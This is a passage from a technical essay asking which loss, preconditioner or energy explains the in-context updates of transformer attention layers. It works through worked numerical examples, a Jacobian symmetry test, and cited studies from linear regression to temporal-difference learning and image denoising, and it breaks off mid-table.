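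The candidates included nearest neighbours, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, one gradient step on all of them at once, and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. On noiseless data, ordinary least squares was clearly the closest to the network's answers, with a normalized squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many linear models fit perfectly, and least squares conventionally takes the one with the smallest weights. The network's answers matched that model's too.

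This match is limited evidence about what the network computes internally. Garg and colleagues point out that least squares is the optimal estimator for this kind of problem, so any network that has learned the task well must agree with it.

The results with noise are more useful because the best predictor then depends on the task. If the noise has variance σ² and the hidden weights have variance τ², the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². The team varied both variances, and the ridge penalty that best matched the network was always the optimal one. This is direct evidence that the training data can determine a regularizer in the in-context loss, though only in the as-if sense.

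Depth also affected which algorithm matched best, even though the data in this experiment had no noise:

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | ordinary least squares |

Without noise, a penalty can only make the predictions worse on average. The penalty that appears at two to four layers is therefore probably a side effect of having too few layers to finish the calculation. Similarly, in the opening section, one gradient step on the plain loss ended at the same w as fully minimizing a regularized loss.

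Behavioural matching can identify the right algorithm only if it is on the list of candidates. It can rank those candidates, and therefore their losses, but it can't produce a loss that nobody has thought of. It also reveals little about mechanism, so Akyürek and colleagues added probes, this time for inputs of four numbers. They could decode the sum Σxᵢyᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. Two-layer probes worked better than linear ones, and they did much worse on a control network whose task always had the same weights. However, the team chose both quantities because they appear in the solution to a squared-error problem. The sum also appears in nearly every algorithm for that problem, so finding it isn't evidence for any particular one.

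### One loss, several paths

Even if squared error is the right loss, there are many ways to minimize it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared two of them with a trained transformer. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Newton-type methods also use its curvature, which for squared error is the matrix S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ. The version that the team studied repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

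M ← 2M − MSM, with w = M Σxᵢyᵢ

In the two-point problem, S is 5 and Σxᵢyᵢ is 3. If M starts at 0.1, Newton's method goes through the following values, all of which gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 also reaches:

| Newton iterations | w | Gradient steps from zero to the same w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5977 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.59999 | 16 |

Each Newton iteration doubles the number of equivalent gradient steps. Exact least squares gets to 0.6 at once by dividing 3 by 5. All three methods minimize the same loss, and their answers are indistinguishable after enough steps, so we have to compare their intermediate answers to tell them apart.

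Fu and colleagues froze a 12-layer transformer and trained a new output layer on the activations after each layer, which gave them an answer from each one. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, produced errors most similar to each layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

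The team also tested inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on this data, because a step small enough for the steep directions is tiny for the flat ones. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on ordinary data. A fixed preconditioner stored in the weights would not explain this, because the steep directions were different in every prompt.

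This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, fits the layers with a similar linear trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method uses one layer per iteration, so it doesn't explain three iterations per layer. The intermediate answers also depend partly on the new output layers, which the team trained to predict as accurately as possible from the activations.

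The result may seem to conflict with the finding that k layers match k steps of the hand-built optimizer, although that optimizer also uses the curvature to transform its input. In any case, the disagreement is about the steps taken to reach the minimum. All the algorithms that Fu and colleagues considered minimize squared error, so their comparison can't test whether that is the network's loss.

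A network may also reach the minimum without taking steps. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, trained two-layer networks to fit a line with an intercept to 50 noisy points. The exact formula for the slope requires dividing by the variance of the inputs. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, but the networks also had layer normalization, which divides a token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries. In two of ten training runs, the reciprocal of this divisor correlated above 0.9 with the reciprocal of the input variance. In the more accurate of the two, the network's output matched the exact formula term by term.

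That network had a mean squared error of 0.000058. Four well-tuned gradient steps had an error of 0.000061, so comparing errors could easily have led to the wrong algorithm. The case is favourable because Hagiwara used the least-squares answer itself as the training target. Most of the other runs were also accurate but did not show such a clear sign of the division.

### When training does not produce plain gradient descent

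The training data also affect which algorithm a network learns. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically for one layer of linear attention. The sequences follow xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is diagonal and multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of magnitude 1. The tokens already contain neighbouring items, as in the experiments with linear networks above.

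If the coordinates of the first item are independent, have the same distribution and average zero, training from a suitable starting point produces a layer that takes exactly one gradient step from zero on the squared-error loss. The layer can still predict poorly. When the first item comes from a normal distribution, its predictions on long sequences average only a fifth of the correct value. W never changes the size of a coordinate, so the layer multiplies each correct prediction by a factor proportional to that coordinate's squared starting size, and a single step size can't suit both large and small coordinates. Because a single step on the recovered loss produces these poor predictions, they are not evidence against that loss.

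Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts with a vector of ones, the trained layer no longer takes a plain gradient step on the squared-error loss. In simulations with items of five numbers, the relevant weight blocks had strong diagonals but were no longer multiples of the identity, which the team interpreted as a form of preconditioning. The layer learned plain gradient descent only when the researchers held the off-diagonal entries at zero during training.

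Their proof uses squared error as the reference loss and rules out only one procedure for minimizing it. The layer could still be taking a preconditioned step on squared error or a plain step on a different loss.

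## Can the same network fit several different losses?

Even for the one-layer network that matched a gradient step almost exactly, it is unclear which loss the step comes from, because several losses can produce the same step.

### One step from zero

Take the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) and the model y = wx again. Both outputs are 1, so we can treat them either as numbers to predict or as class labels, with +1 and −1 standing for two classes. At least three losses then make sense:

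- squared error, ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²
- logistic loss, Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢwxᵢ)), a standard loss for two classes, which is small when wxᵢ is far from zero and has the same sign as the label
- inner-product loss, −Σᵢ yᵢwxᵢ, which keeps falling as the predictions grow in the direction of the outputs

Their negative gradients, which gradient descent multiplies by the step size and adds to w, are

squared error: Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ) xᵢ

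logistic: Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢwxᵢ))

inner-product: Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

At w = 0 these become Σyᵢxᵢ, ½Σyᵢxᵢ and Σyᵢxᵢ, or 3, 1.5 and 3 for our two points. If the logistic loss gets twice the step size of the others, all three losses take w to 0.3. The factor of ½ is the same for any set of points, so no choice of prompt can separate the losses after one step. They separate only when the descent continues:

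| Loss | Step size | w after 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.525 | approaches 0.6 |
| logistic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.705 | grows without limit |
| inner-product | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | grows without limit |

The logistic loss has no minimum here, because every positive w puts both points in the right class and a larger w always lowers the loss. The second step on the inner-product loss happens to give 0.6, the least-squares answer. Anyone who saw only that answer might think the network had solved least squares exactly.

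A regularizer is also undetectable from the first step. The penalty ½w² has zero gradient at w = 0, so when it is added to the squared error, the first step still takes w to 0.3. The second step takes w to 0.42 instead of 0.45.

*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates a general result that explains these coincidences. Under mild conditions on the loss, one gradient step on a linear model has the form of linear attention. The keys are the inputs, and the values are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each prediction, so the loss affects the step only through the values. When the starting weights are zero, every prediction is zero, and each value depends only on that example's target. If the targets are all +1 or −1, any loss that treats the two signs alike gives the same step except for its size, provided the loss isn't flat at zero.

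*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes this general correspondence as ambiguous because it specifies neither the form of the loss nor the dataset. The criticism seems right. The correspondence guarantees that some loss will fit a layer of linear attention, so we can't use it to identify which loss that is.

### Two accounts of linear attention

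The ambiguity isn't just a curiosity of small examples, since researchers who design sequence models really do describe linear attention in two ways.

In the familiar account from von Oswald and colleagues, linear attention takes a gradient step on squared error. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, reach the same account from the exact least-squares solution, which multiplies the sum of values times keys by the inverse of a matrix that records how the keys vary together. Replacing this matrix with the identity gives linear attention, which is also exactly one gradient step of size 1, from zero, on the squared error over all the pairs so far. In the two-point problem, leaving out the division by 5 gives w = 3 instead of 0.6. Wang and colleagues therefore consider linear attention a crude form of least squares, optimal only if the keys are at right angles to one another and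 have length 1. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, also describe linear attention as a single batch step from zero.

The other account starts from the way linear attention processes a sequence. The layer keeps a matrix S, its implicit model, and adds one product of a value and a key for every new token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss that has this update as its gradient step and found the inner-product loss −⟨Skₜ, vₜ⟩. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) gives the same derivation. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) also give it in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, and add that this loss has no finite minimizer.

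In the squared-error account, the network starts again from w = 0 at every position and takes one step using all the pairs seen so far. With a step size of 0.1, this gives 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 after the second point. In the inner-product account, the network continues from the previous state and uses only the new pair, so w goes to 0.1 and then to 0.3. Squared error doesn't fit this second procedure, because a step from w = 0.1 on the squared error of the point (2, 1) alone adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) × 2 and ends at 0.26 instead of 0.3. DeltaNet, a layer with squared error built into its design, uses this update.

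Both accounts explain why linear attention's outputs can grow very large on long sequences and make training unstable, so this failure doesn't help decide between them. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to a loss with no lower bound. According to Wang and colleagues, it happens because linear attention lacks an inverse matrix that would have kept the outputs bounded.

The learned step size, N/(N + d + 1) for standard normal inputs, looks like better evidence. Under squared error, too large a step overshoots the minimum. On our two points, any step above 0.4 makes the loss higher than it was at zero. The inner-product loss falls with a step of any size, so it gives no reason to stop at a particular value.

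The trouble with this argument is that the training loss determined the step size. For one layer of linear attention, Mahankali and colleagues rewrite the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge regression solution. Training therefore finds the step size that brings Σyᵢxᵢ closest, on average, to the ridge solution. Squared error is the natural explanation of why the layer learned this step size, and by the same reasoning, squared error with a regularizer is at least as natural. But the trained layer contains only the number, which works equally well as a step size for the inner-product loss.

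The accounts also differ for linear attention with forgetting, in which the layer shrinks S before each addition. Wang and colleagues derive this from a squared error that gives less weight to older pairs. Zhong and colleagues derive it from the inner-product loss with a regularizer on the size of S. If the layer halves w before adding the second point, w goes from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.25. A batch step that gives the first point half the weight also produces 0.1 × (½ × 1 + 2) = 0.25. So even when we can see forgetting in the network, we can describe it as either a regularizer in the loss or weights on the training examples.

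### A different loss or a preconditioner?

Another ambiguity remains after we settle on squared error. Either a different loss or a preconditioner can make a step differ from plain gradient descent.

Ahn and colleagues proved what the best single layer of linear attention does when some input directions vary more than others. In their setting, the inputs come from a normal distribution with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along its main directions, and the hidden weights are standard normal. A layer that reaches the lowest possible training loss takes one step from zero on the mean squared error, with a preconditioner that multiplies the gradient along direction i by

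1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

where n is the number of examples. The first term compensates for the spread of the inputs. The second is the same for every direction and matters most when there are few examples, and Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regularizer. If all the variances are 1, the formula reduces to n/(n + d + 1), the step size from before.

With two directions of variance 4 and 1, the preconditioner depends on the number of examples like this:

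| Examples | Factor for variance 4 | Factor for variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.625 |
| very many | 0.25 | 1 |

This formula depends only on the training prompts. The layer stores the result in its weights and applies it to any later prompt, even if it doesn't suit the inputs. If we train on prompts of ten examples and then swap the two variances, the layer's implicit weights, averaged over prompts, are 2.5 times too large in one direction and a fifth of the correct size in the other. A method that computed its preconditioner from the prompt would avoid this error.

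So far it seems clear that the network has a squared-error loss and a preconditioner. But we can get rid of the preconditioner by changing coordinates. Any preconditioner A that is symmetric and positive definite (it never turns the gradient by 90 degrees or more) can be written as BBᵀ for some matrix B. Now describe the model by weights u, with w = Bu, and take a plain gradient step in u:

u ← u − Bᵀ∇L(w)

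Multiplying both sides by B gives

w ← w − BBᵀ∇L(w) = w − A∇L(w)

which is the preconditioned step. Since w·x equals u·(Bᵀx), the weights u belong to a linear model with inputs Bᵀx. A preconditioned step on the original inputs is therefore a plain step on transformed inputs. In the last row of the table, the transformation halves the first coordinate, which makes both coordinates vary equally. The attention weights can't tell us which description is right, because they contain only A.

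Sometimes the task makes one description more natural. Ahn and colleagues also considered prompts in which a fixed matrix has distorted the inputs. The outputs are a linear function of the original inputs, but the network receives only the distorted ones, whose covariance is Σ. For networks with several layers, they proved that preconditioners proportional to Σ⁻¹ are essentially critical points of the training loss, where its slope is zero. This preconditioner exactly undoes the distortion, so the network does plain gradient descent on the original inputs.

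Training need not end at a given critical point, so they also trained three-layer networks on prompts with 20 examples and inputs of five numbers. They restricted the weights so that each layer had only one free matrix. Over five runs, all three matrices approached multiples of Σ⁻¹, while their distance from multiples of the identity stayed about constant. That rules out plain gradient descent on the distorted inputs, but not on the original ones.

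When researchers relaxed the restriction, the networks also changed the inputs from one layer to the next. We can describe this as a series of steps on different losses, since each layer works with different inputs, or as steps on the original loss with a preconditioner that depends on the prompt.

The preconditioner can also have the same effect as a regularizer. Suppose the prompt contains a single example with input (1, 1) and output 1. Infinitely many linear models fit it exactly. Plain gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (0.5, 0.5), but with preconditioning factors of 0.25 and 1 it ends at (0.2, 0.8). For the query (1, 0), these models predict 0.5 and 0.2. Both fit the example exactly, but the second minimizes 4w₁² + w₂² among all the linear models that do. Someone who saw only the final predictions could reasonably conclude that the loss includes a very weak penalty of this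 form.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) show in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that if a small update lowers a loss, some symmetric positive definite matrix turns the loss's negative gradient into that update. This is discouraging for recovering a network's objective, because the same update can be described this way for any loss it lowers. The proof requires only that the update and the negative gradient are less than 90 degrees apart. The authors include in-context learning, with the network's layers as the time steps.

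For example, suppose two losses measure the squared distance from w to (1, 1) and from w to (1, −1). A small step from w = (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) lowers both losses and is a preconditioned gradient step on each, although their minima lie on opposite sides of the path. If we allow any preconditioner at any layer and for any prompt, saying that the network does preconditioned gradient descent on L means little more than that L goes down.

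### Several objectives at once

*Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear-attention network as optimizing several objectives at once. The examples in each prompt are short sequences of zeros and ones from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The last state of each sequence is the output and the earlier states are the input. All the sequences in a prompt share transition probabilities, which change from prompt to prompt.

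Zeros and ones do not average to zero, so this task lacks the symmetry that made most of the weight blocks zero in the regression task. Ding and colleagues derived the best single layer for sequences of two states and found that the blocks a and b, which were zero for regression, are generally nonzero here. Their formula also contains a plus-or-minus sign, so two different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

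They then proved that when a deeper network's weights have this structure, each layer changes the implicit weights w by a combination of gradients from two groups of objectives. The first group contains the squared error and, for each input coordinate k, a linear objective equal to the average of −xₖ(w·x). The second group comes from the block a and contains quadratic and cubic terms, including the cube of the prediction error. This fits the earlier check on a, because a non-zero a puts squared outputs into the layer's answer and the gradient of a cube is a square. The result holds exactly for every prompt, and each layer has its own weighting of the objectives.

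Whether this is really several objectives depends partly on how we count. Within the first group, a layer applies the same preconditioner to every gradient, so it takes a single step on their weighted sum. If the squared error has a positive weight in this sum, we can complete the square:

(w·x − y)² − (b·x)(w·x) = (w·x − y − ½ b·x)² + terms without w

The right-hand side is one squared error with different target outputs. In the two-point problem, setting b = 0.4 changes the targets from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 1.4 and moves the minimum from 0.6 to 0.8. The linear objectives are therefore equivalent to squared error on an in-context training set with changed targets. Only the objectives with cubic terms depart from squared error, because changing the targets can't reproduce those terms.

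Ding and colleagues also checked whether a trained network optimizes these objectives from layer to layer. They trained a ten-layer network on prompts with 100 sequences of five states and computed every objective after each layer. They also measured the distance to the Pareto front, the set of solutions where no objective can improve without making another worse. The network moved toward the front in the early layers, but beyond a certain depth all the objective values rose together.

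A trade-off would improve some objectives at the expense of others, so it can't explain this. Ding and colleagues suggest that the restricted form of the weights may prevent further progress. Another possibility is that the late layers were never minimizing these objectives. Training scored only the final answer to the query, and the theorem allows the weights on the objectives to be positive or negative. A layer can therefore be a combination of these gradients and still increase every objective. For those layers, the theorem correctly describes the arithmetic but doesn't identify a loss that the network minimizes.

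### Which differences can we test?

Some differences between candidate losses don't affect the network, so there is no point in looking for evidence about them. Adding a term that doesn't involve w, such as ½Σyᵢ², leaves the gradient unchanged. Multiplying the loss by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying the step size by that number. Replacing a fixed preconditioner with transformed inputs leaves the predictions at every step unchanged.

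The right experiment reveals other differences. The results below are for the two-point problem with the step sizes from the first table. Absolute error is the loss Σ|wxᵢ − yᵢ|, with a step size of 0.1.

| Loss | Second step from zero | One step from w = 0.2 | One step from zero, second output changed to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared error | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| squared error plus ½w² | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
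| logistic | 0.527 | 0.451 | 0.7 |
| inner-product | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| absolute error | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Absolute error gives the same results as the inner-product loss in the first two tests. Only the unusual output exposes it, because its gradient depends on the sign of an error and not on its size. The unusual output doesn't separate the other four. (Logistic loss is meant for two labels, and its entry comes from putting 3 into the formula anyway.)

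These tests work only if we hold the rest of the description fixed. For example, if each layer can have its own step size, the second step no longer distinguishes the two losses, because the inner-product loss with steps of 0.1 and 0.05 also gives 0.3 and then 0.45. A second prompt containing only the point (1, 1) does distinguish them. Two steps of 0.1 on squared error end at 0.19, while the inner-product loss with steps of 0.1 and 0.05 ends at 0.15.

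The non-zero start has a similar loophole. From w = 0.2, the errors on the two points are 0.8 and 0.6. If we treat these errors as the targets, one step on the inner-product loss adds 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = 0.2 and reaches w = 0.4, the same weight that a step on squared error reaches with the original targets. So we have to decide what the in-context training set is before we can test the loss.

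If we apply a one-layer network repeatedly, as von Oswald and colleagues did, we also have to choose what counts as a second step. In the hand-chosen layer, the first pass leaves outputs of 0.7 and 0.4 in the context, and the second pass works on these remaining errors, so w goes to 0.45. If we instead restore the original outputs before the second pass and keep only the query's running answer, w goes to 0.6, as it does on the inner-product loss. In a deeper network, we can find out what a second step does by checking whether the layers update the context tokens and intervening on those updates.

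The most helpful restriction is to require the same preconditioner for every prompt. On squared error, the network's update at w is −A(Sw − c), where S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and c = Σyᵢxᵢ. Suppose another loss, with its own fixed preconditioner, produces the same updates. Its gradient must then be K(Sw − c) for some fixed matrix K. The second derivatives of any loss form a symmetric matrix, so KS must be symmetric for every prompt. A prompt with a single example x has S = xxᵀ, which makes KS symmetric only if x is an eigenvector of K. If the prompts include examples in every direction, K must be a multiple of the identity, and the other loss is squared error again, up to a constant and a scale factor.

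This argument requires the network's updates at many values of w. A single step from zero gives us only Ac, which fits squared error and the inner-product loss equally well no matter how many prompts we try.

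## When does a network's update follow no loss at all?

The argument about fixed preconditioners used the fact that a loss's second derivatives form a symmetric matrix. The same fact gives a test that can rule out all possible losses at once.

### The symmetry test

Suppose an algorithm changes its parameters w by a small multiple of F(w), where F is smooth and defined for every w. If F is the negative gradient of a loss, each first derivative of F is a negated second derivative of the loss. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so a small change in w₂ must change the first component of F as much as an equal change in w₁ changes the second. The same holds for every pair of parameters, so the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its first derivatives, must be symmetric at every w.

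The converse holds on any domain without holes, such as the space of all w. If the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, we can build the loss by adding up −F along a path from some starting point, because every path to the same w gives the same total. This result is known as Poincaré's lemma, and *A characterization of proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) relies on it for a theorem about image restoration.

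With one parameter, the Jacobian is a single number, so it always passes the symmetry test. Any smooth rule for updating w in the two-point problem, where y = wx, is therefore gradient descent on some loss. The simplest update rules that follow no loss have two parameters.

### A spiral that no loss explains

Take F(w) = −Aw, with

A = ( 1, −1 ; 1, 1 )

The off-diagonal entries of A differ, so F isn't the gradient of any function. But the rule still looks like optimization, because w·Aw = w₁² + w₂², so every small step brings w closer to zero. A step of size 0.1 shortens w by 9.4% and turns it clockwise by about 6 degrees, taking (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), for example. Repeated steps make w spiral into the origin.

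The turning rules out a loss. If there were one, its gradient would be Aw, which on the unit circle has a component of length 1 pointing counterclockwise along the circle. Going once counterclockwise around the circle would therefore raise the loss by 2π, which is impossible because the path ends where it started.

The update still follows no loss if we allow a fixed, symmetric, positive definite preconditioner P. Suppose that F = −P∇L for some loss L. Then A = PH, where H is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of L. PH has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^½HP^½, so its eigenvalues must be real, but the eigenvalues of A are 1 + i and 1 − i.

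The only way out is a preconditioner that changes with w, such as the ones that Shoji and colleagues construct. For the loss ½‖w‖², their best-conditioned choice is

( 1, 1 ; 1, 3 ) at w = (1, 0), and ( 3, −1 ; −1, 1 ) at w = (0, 1)

This preconditioner rotates with w, so it produces the rotation that the loss can't produce. It must also be discontinuous at w = 0. If it were continuous there, it would act like a fixed preconditioner near the origin, and the eigenvalues rule out a fixed preconditioner there for any smooth loss.

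### Linear attention over several steps

In the hand-chosen layer from the one-layer case, each context token's output slot holds the error that remains, rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ. Now replace the identity in the key-query block with an arbitrary matrix Q. The layer then changes rⱼ by −η Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢᵀQxⱼ, which is the same as changing the implicit model by

w ← w − ηQᵀ(Sw − c)

where S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and c = Σyᵢxᵢ, as before. The bracket is the gradient of the squared error. If we repeat the layer, each pass applies this rule at a new w.

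Suppose one fixed preconditioner P makes this a gradient step in every context, with a loss that may depend on the context. The gradient of that loss is ηP⁻¹Qᵀ(Sw − c), so P⁻¹QᵀS must be symmetric for every S. P⁻¹Qᵀ must then be a multiple of the identity, as the argument with single-example prompts showed. Q is therefore a multiple of P and, like P, symmetric. If the multiple is positive, Q is also positive definite and the loss is squared error. If it is negative, each step increases the squared error, and the loss the layer descends has no minimum.

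The three-layer networks of Ahn and colleagues nearly meet this condition, because their matrices approached multiples of an inverse covariance matrix, which is symmetric and positive definite. But a network can solve regression well without meeting it. If Qᵀ is the matrix A of the spiral, a small enough step still lowers the squared error in every context, since the gradient g satisfies gᵀAg = ‖g‖², and repeated steps reach the least-squares fit.

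This network's update is unusual only in the path it takes. Suppose the network starts from w = 0 with η = 0.1 and receives the examples (1, 0) with output 1 and (0, 1) with output 0. For the query (0, 1), plain gradient descent on the squared error would give the correct answer, 0, at every step. This network's answer rises to 0.35 by the eighth step before it returns to 0.

Checking only one context can miss the problem. If the second input is (0, 3) instead of (0, 1), the matrix AS has real eigenvalues 7.6 and 2.4, so some fixed preconditioner makes the update a gradient step in that context. We have to check several contexts to find that no single preconditioner works for all of them.

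We also need to observe the update at several values of w, since the Jacobian describes how the update changes with w. A single step from a fixed start always fits some loss, because it gives only one vector v per context, and v is the negative gradient of the linear loss −v·w.

The test should also be run on each layer separately, because a whole network can fail it even if every layer passes. When two gradient steps on different losses are taken one after the other, the Jacobian of the combined update is the product of two symmetric matrices, which usually isn't symmetric.

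### A trained network that does not follow a gradient

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser et al., 2024) describes a real case. Each prompt records the states an agent passes through and the rewards it collects. The network must predict the value of a state, which is the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each further step.

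Let φ be the feature vector of a state, φ′ that of the next state and R the reward between them. If w·φ is the estimated value, temporal-difference learning (TD) makes the update

w ← w + α (R + γw·φ′ − w·φ) φ

This update has the form of a gradient step on squared error with the target R + γw·φ′, but it leaves out the target's dependence on w.

Suppose an agent cycles through three states, each with its own separate feature, and γ is 0.9. Over one full cycle, the Jacobian of the summed update is −α times

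( 1, −0.9, 0 ; 0, 1, −0.9 ; −0.9, 0, 1 )

This matrix isn't symmetric, and two of its eigenvalues are 1.45 ± 0.78i, so the update isn't the gradient of any loss, even with a fixed preconditioner. With only two alternating states, the matrix would be ( 1, −0.9 ; −0.9, 1 ), which is symmetric, so the update could be a gradient.

Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with linear attention can carry out one round of TD per layer. When they trained such networks on randomly generated tasks, the weights consistently converged to the ones that implement TD. The same architecture can also implement the residual gradient method, which, unlike TD, includes the target's dependence on w. Training may have led to TD instead because the team used TD to train the networks. For a single layer, they proved that weights already in a set that implements TD stay in that set during training, but they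 did not prove that training always brings the weights into it.

In the three-state example, both methods stop at the correct values, where the squared TD error is zero. So the as-if claim can hold for a network like this while the gradient claim fails.

### A loss over the model or an energy over the tokens?

Papers that describe attention as gradient descent differ in what they say is updated. So far, the context has stayed fixed and the updates have changed the parameters w of the implicit model. Other papers have the updates change the tokens instead, and look for an energy, a function of the activations whose gradient the layer follows.

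For the two-point problem, the hand-chosen layer takes an exact gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared error, but its update to the query token does not follow the gradient of any energy over that token. The step turns the token (x, 0) into (x, −0.3x). The update to the second entry depends on the first entry, but the first entry never changes, whatever the second is. The Jacobian of the update over the query token is therefore ( 0, 0 ; −0.3, 0 ), which is not symmetric, but the Jacobian of a gradient must be symmetric.

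If we hold the inputs fixed and let only the context's output slots move, the update descends the energy ½(Σxᵢyᵢ)². In the first step, this energy falls from 4.5 to 1.125, while the squared-error loss falls from 1 to 0.325. The energy equals half the squared slope of the loss, so it reaches zero at the least-squares fit, where the loss is still 0.1. Although both are minimized at the same fit, they are different functions, and it would be a mistake to take a recovered energy for the in-context loss.

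Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found an energy of this kind in trained networks. Each prompt contains clean samples x₁, …, x_L from a random distribution and one noisy sample, and the network must remove the noise. After training, the key-query and value products were close to multiples of the identity, βI and αI. With softmax attention, the layer's output is then one gradient step of size α, starting from the noisy sample, on

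E(s) = ‖s‖²/(2α) − (1/β) log Σₜ exp(β xₜ·s)

Here the starting point varies from prompt to prompt, so even a single layer can fail the symmetry test. The Jacobian of the output is the value product times Y times the key-query product, where Y is the attention-weighted covariance matrix of the context tokens. Smart and colleagues point out that this Jacobian must be symmetric for an energy to exist. It is symmetric if both products are multiples of the identity. More generally, if the key-query product is invertible, the Jacobian is symmetric in every context only if the value product is a multiple of the key-query product's transpose.

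The network shouldn't output the minimum of this energy. In the version with linear attention, the clean samples lie in a random subspace with variance 2, and the noise has variance 1. The best answer projects the noisy sample onto the subspace and multiplies the projection by 2/3. One step does this when the context is long, but two steps multiply the projection by 4/9, and further steps shrink it toward zero. A description of the network therefore has to include the number of steps as well as the energy.

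The known conditions become stricter when a layer runs repeatedly and all the tokens move. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, proved that an energy falls continuously for a single attention head if the value matrix equals the symmetric part of the key-query product and the product's antisymmetric part has no effect on the space spanned by the initial tokens. With several heads, their proof also requires the heads to work in mutually orthogonal subspaces. These conditions are sufficient, so a network that violates them might still have some other energy.

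They also tested whether such an energy is useful. When they added a penalty that pushed the weights of looped attention networks toward symmetry, accuracy on Sudoku puzzles dropped. A single-head version failed even to reduce the training loss. The accurate networks were close to the boundary between convergence and chaos, whereas the energy-based networks converged and did worse. This is evidence that training doesn't favour an energy on this task, though the networks were small and lacked the per-token layers of a full transformer.

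### Changing the metric

Softmax makes an energy over all the tokens harder to find because it divides each token's attention weights by a different sum. For example, if two tokens are the numbers 0 and 1 and the key, query and value weights are all 1, nudging the second token changes the first token's update by 0.5 per unit, but nudging the first changes the second token's update by only 0.07 per unit. *Sinkformers* (2021) proves more generally, for distributions of tokens, that softmax attention isn't a gradient flow under the usual Wasserstein metric, which measures how far tokens must move to turn one distribution into another.

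The later paper *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) changes the metric. It uses the interaction energy Σᵢⱼ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ), whose ordinary gradient for token i is 2Σⱼ xⱼ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ). Dividing this gradient by twice the token's softmax denominator gives exactly the attention update when the key, query and value matrices are the identity. The new metric therefore acts as a preconditioner that rescales each token's gradient by a positive number, which depends on the current tokens.

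A preconditioner that can change with the state can turn almost any update into a gradient step, but this one is limited because its formula comes from the softmax and doesn't depend on the update's direction. That makes the result more informative than a metric fitted afterward, though it applies only to very special weights. A learned value matrix can attract tokens, repel them or do both, and Zimin and colleagues explicitly decline to say that transformers consistently minimize or maximize one fixed energy.

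In *SympFormer*, Stein, Maier and colleagues (2026) make the construction rigorous for distributions that extend over the whole space, a case earlier work had left open. They assume a symmetric key-query product and leave out masking, layer normalization and multiple heads. They also stress that finding an energy alone is not enough, because the metric determines which direction is steepest descent.

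### The same question in image restoration

Researchers who restore images met this problem some years earlier. They often minimize a loss with two terms, one that penalizes mismatch with the measurements and a regularizer that penalizes implausible images. Romano, Elad and Milanfar proposed building the regularizer ½xᵀ(x − f(x)) from an existing denoiser f, a program that removes noise from an image. Their method, regularization by denoising, treats x − f(x) as the regularizer's gradient and gives excellent results.

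Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, showed that this explanation fails for most practical denoisers. If the Jacobian of f isn't symmetric, no regularizer at all has the gradient x − f(x). They then changed one pixel at a time to estimate the Jacobians of six denoisers on 17 small image patches, and computed ‖J − Jᵀ‖²/‖J‖²:

| Denoiser | Average asymmetry |
|---|---|
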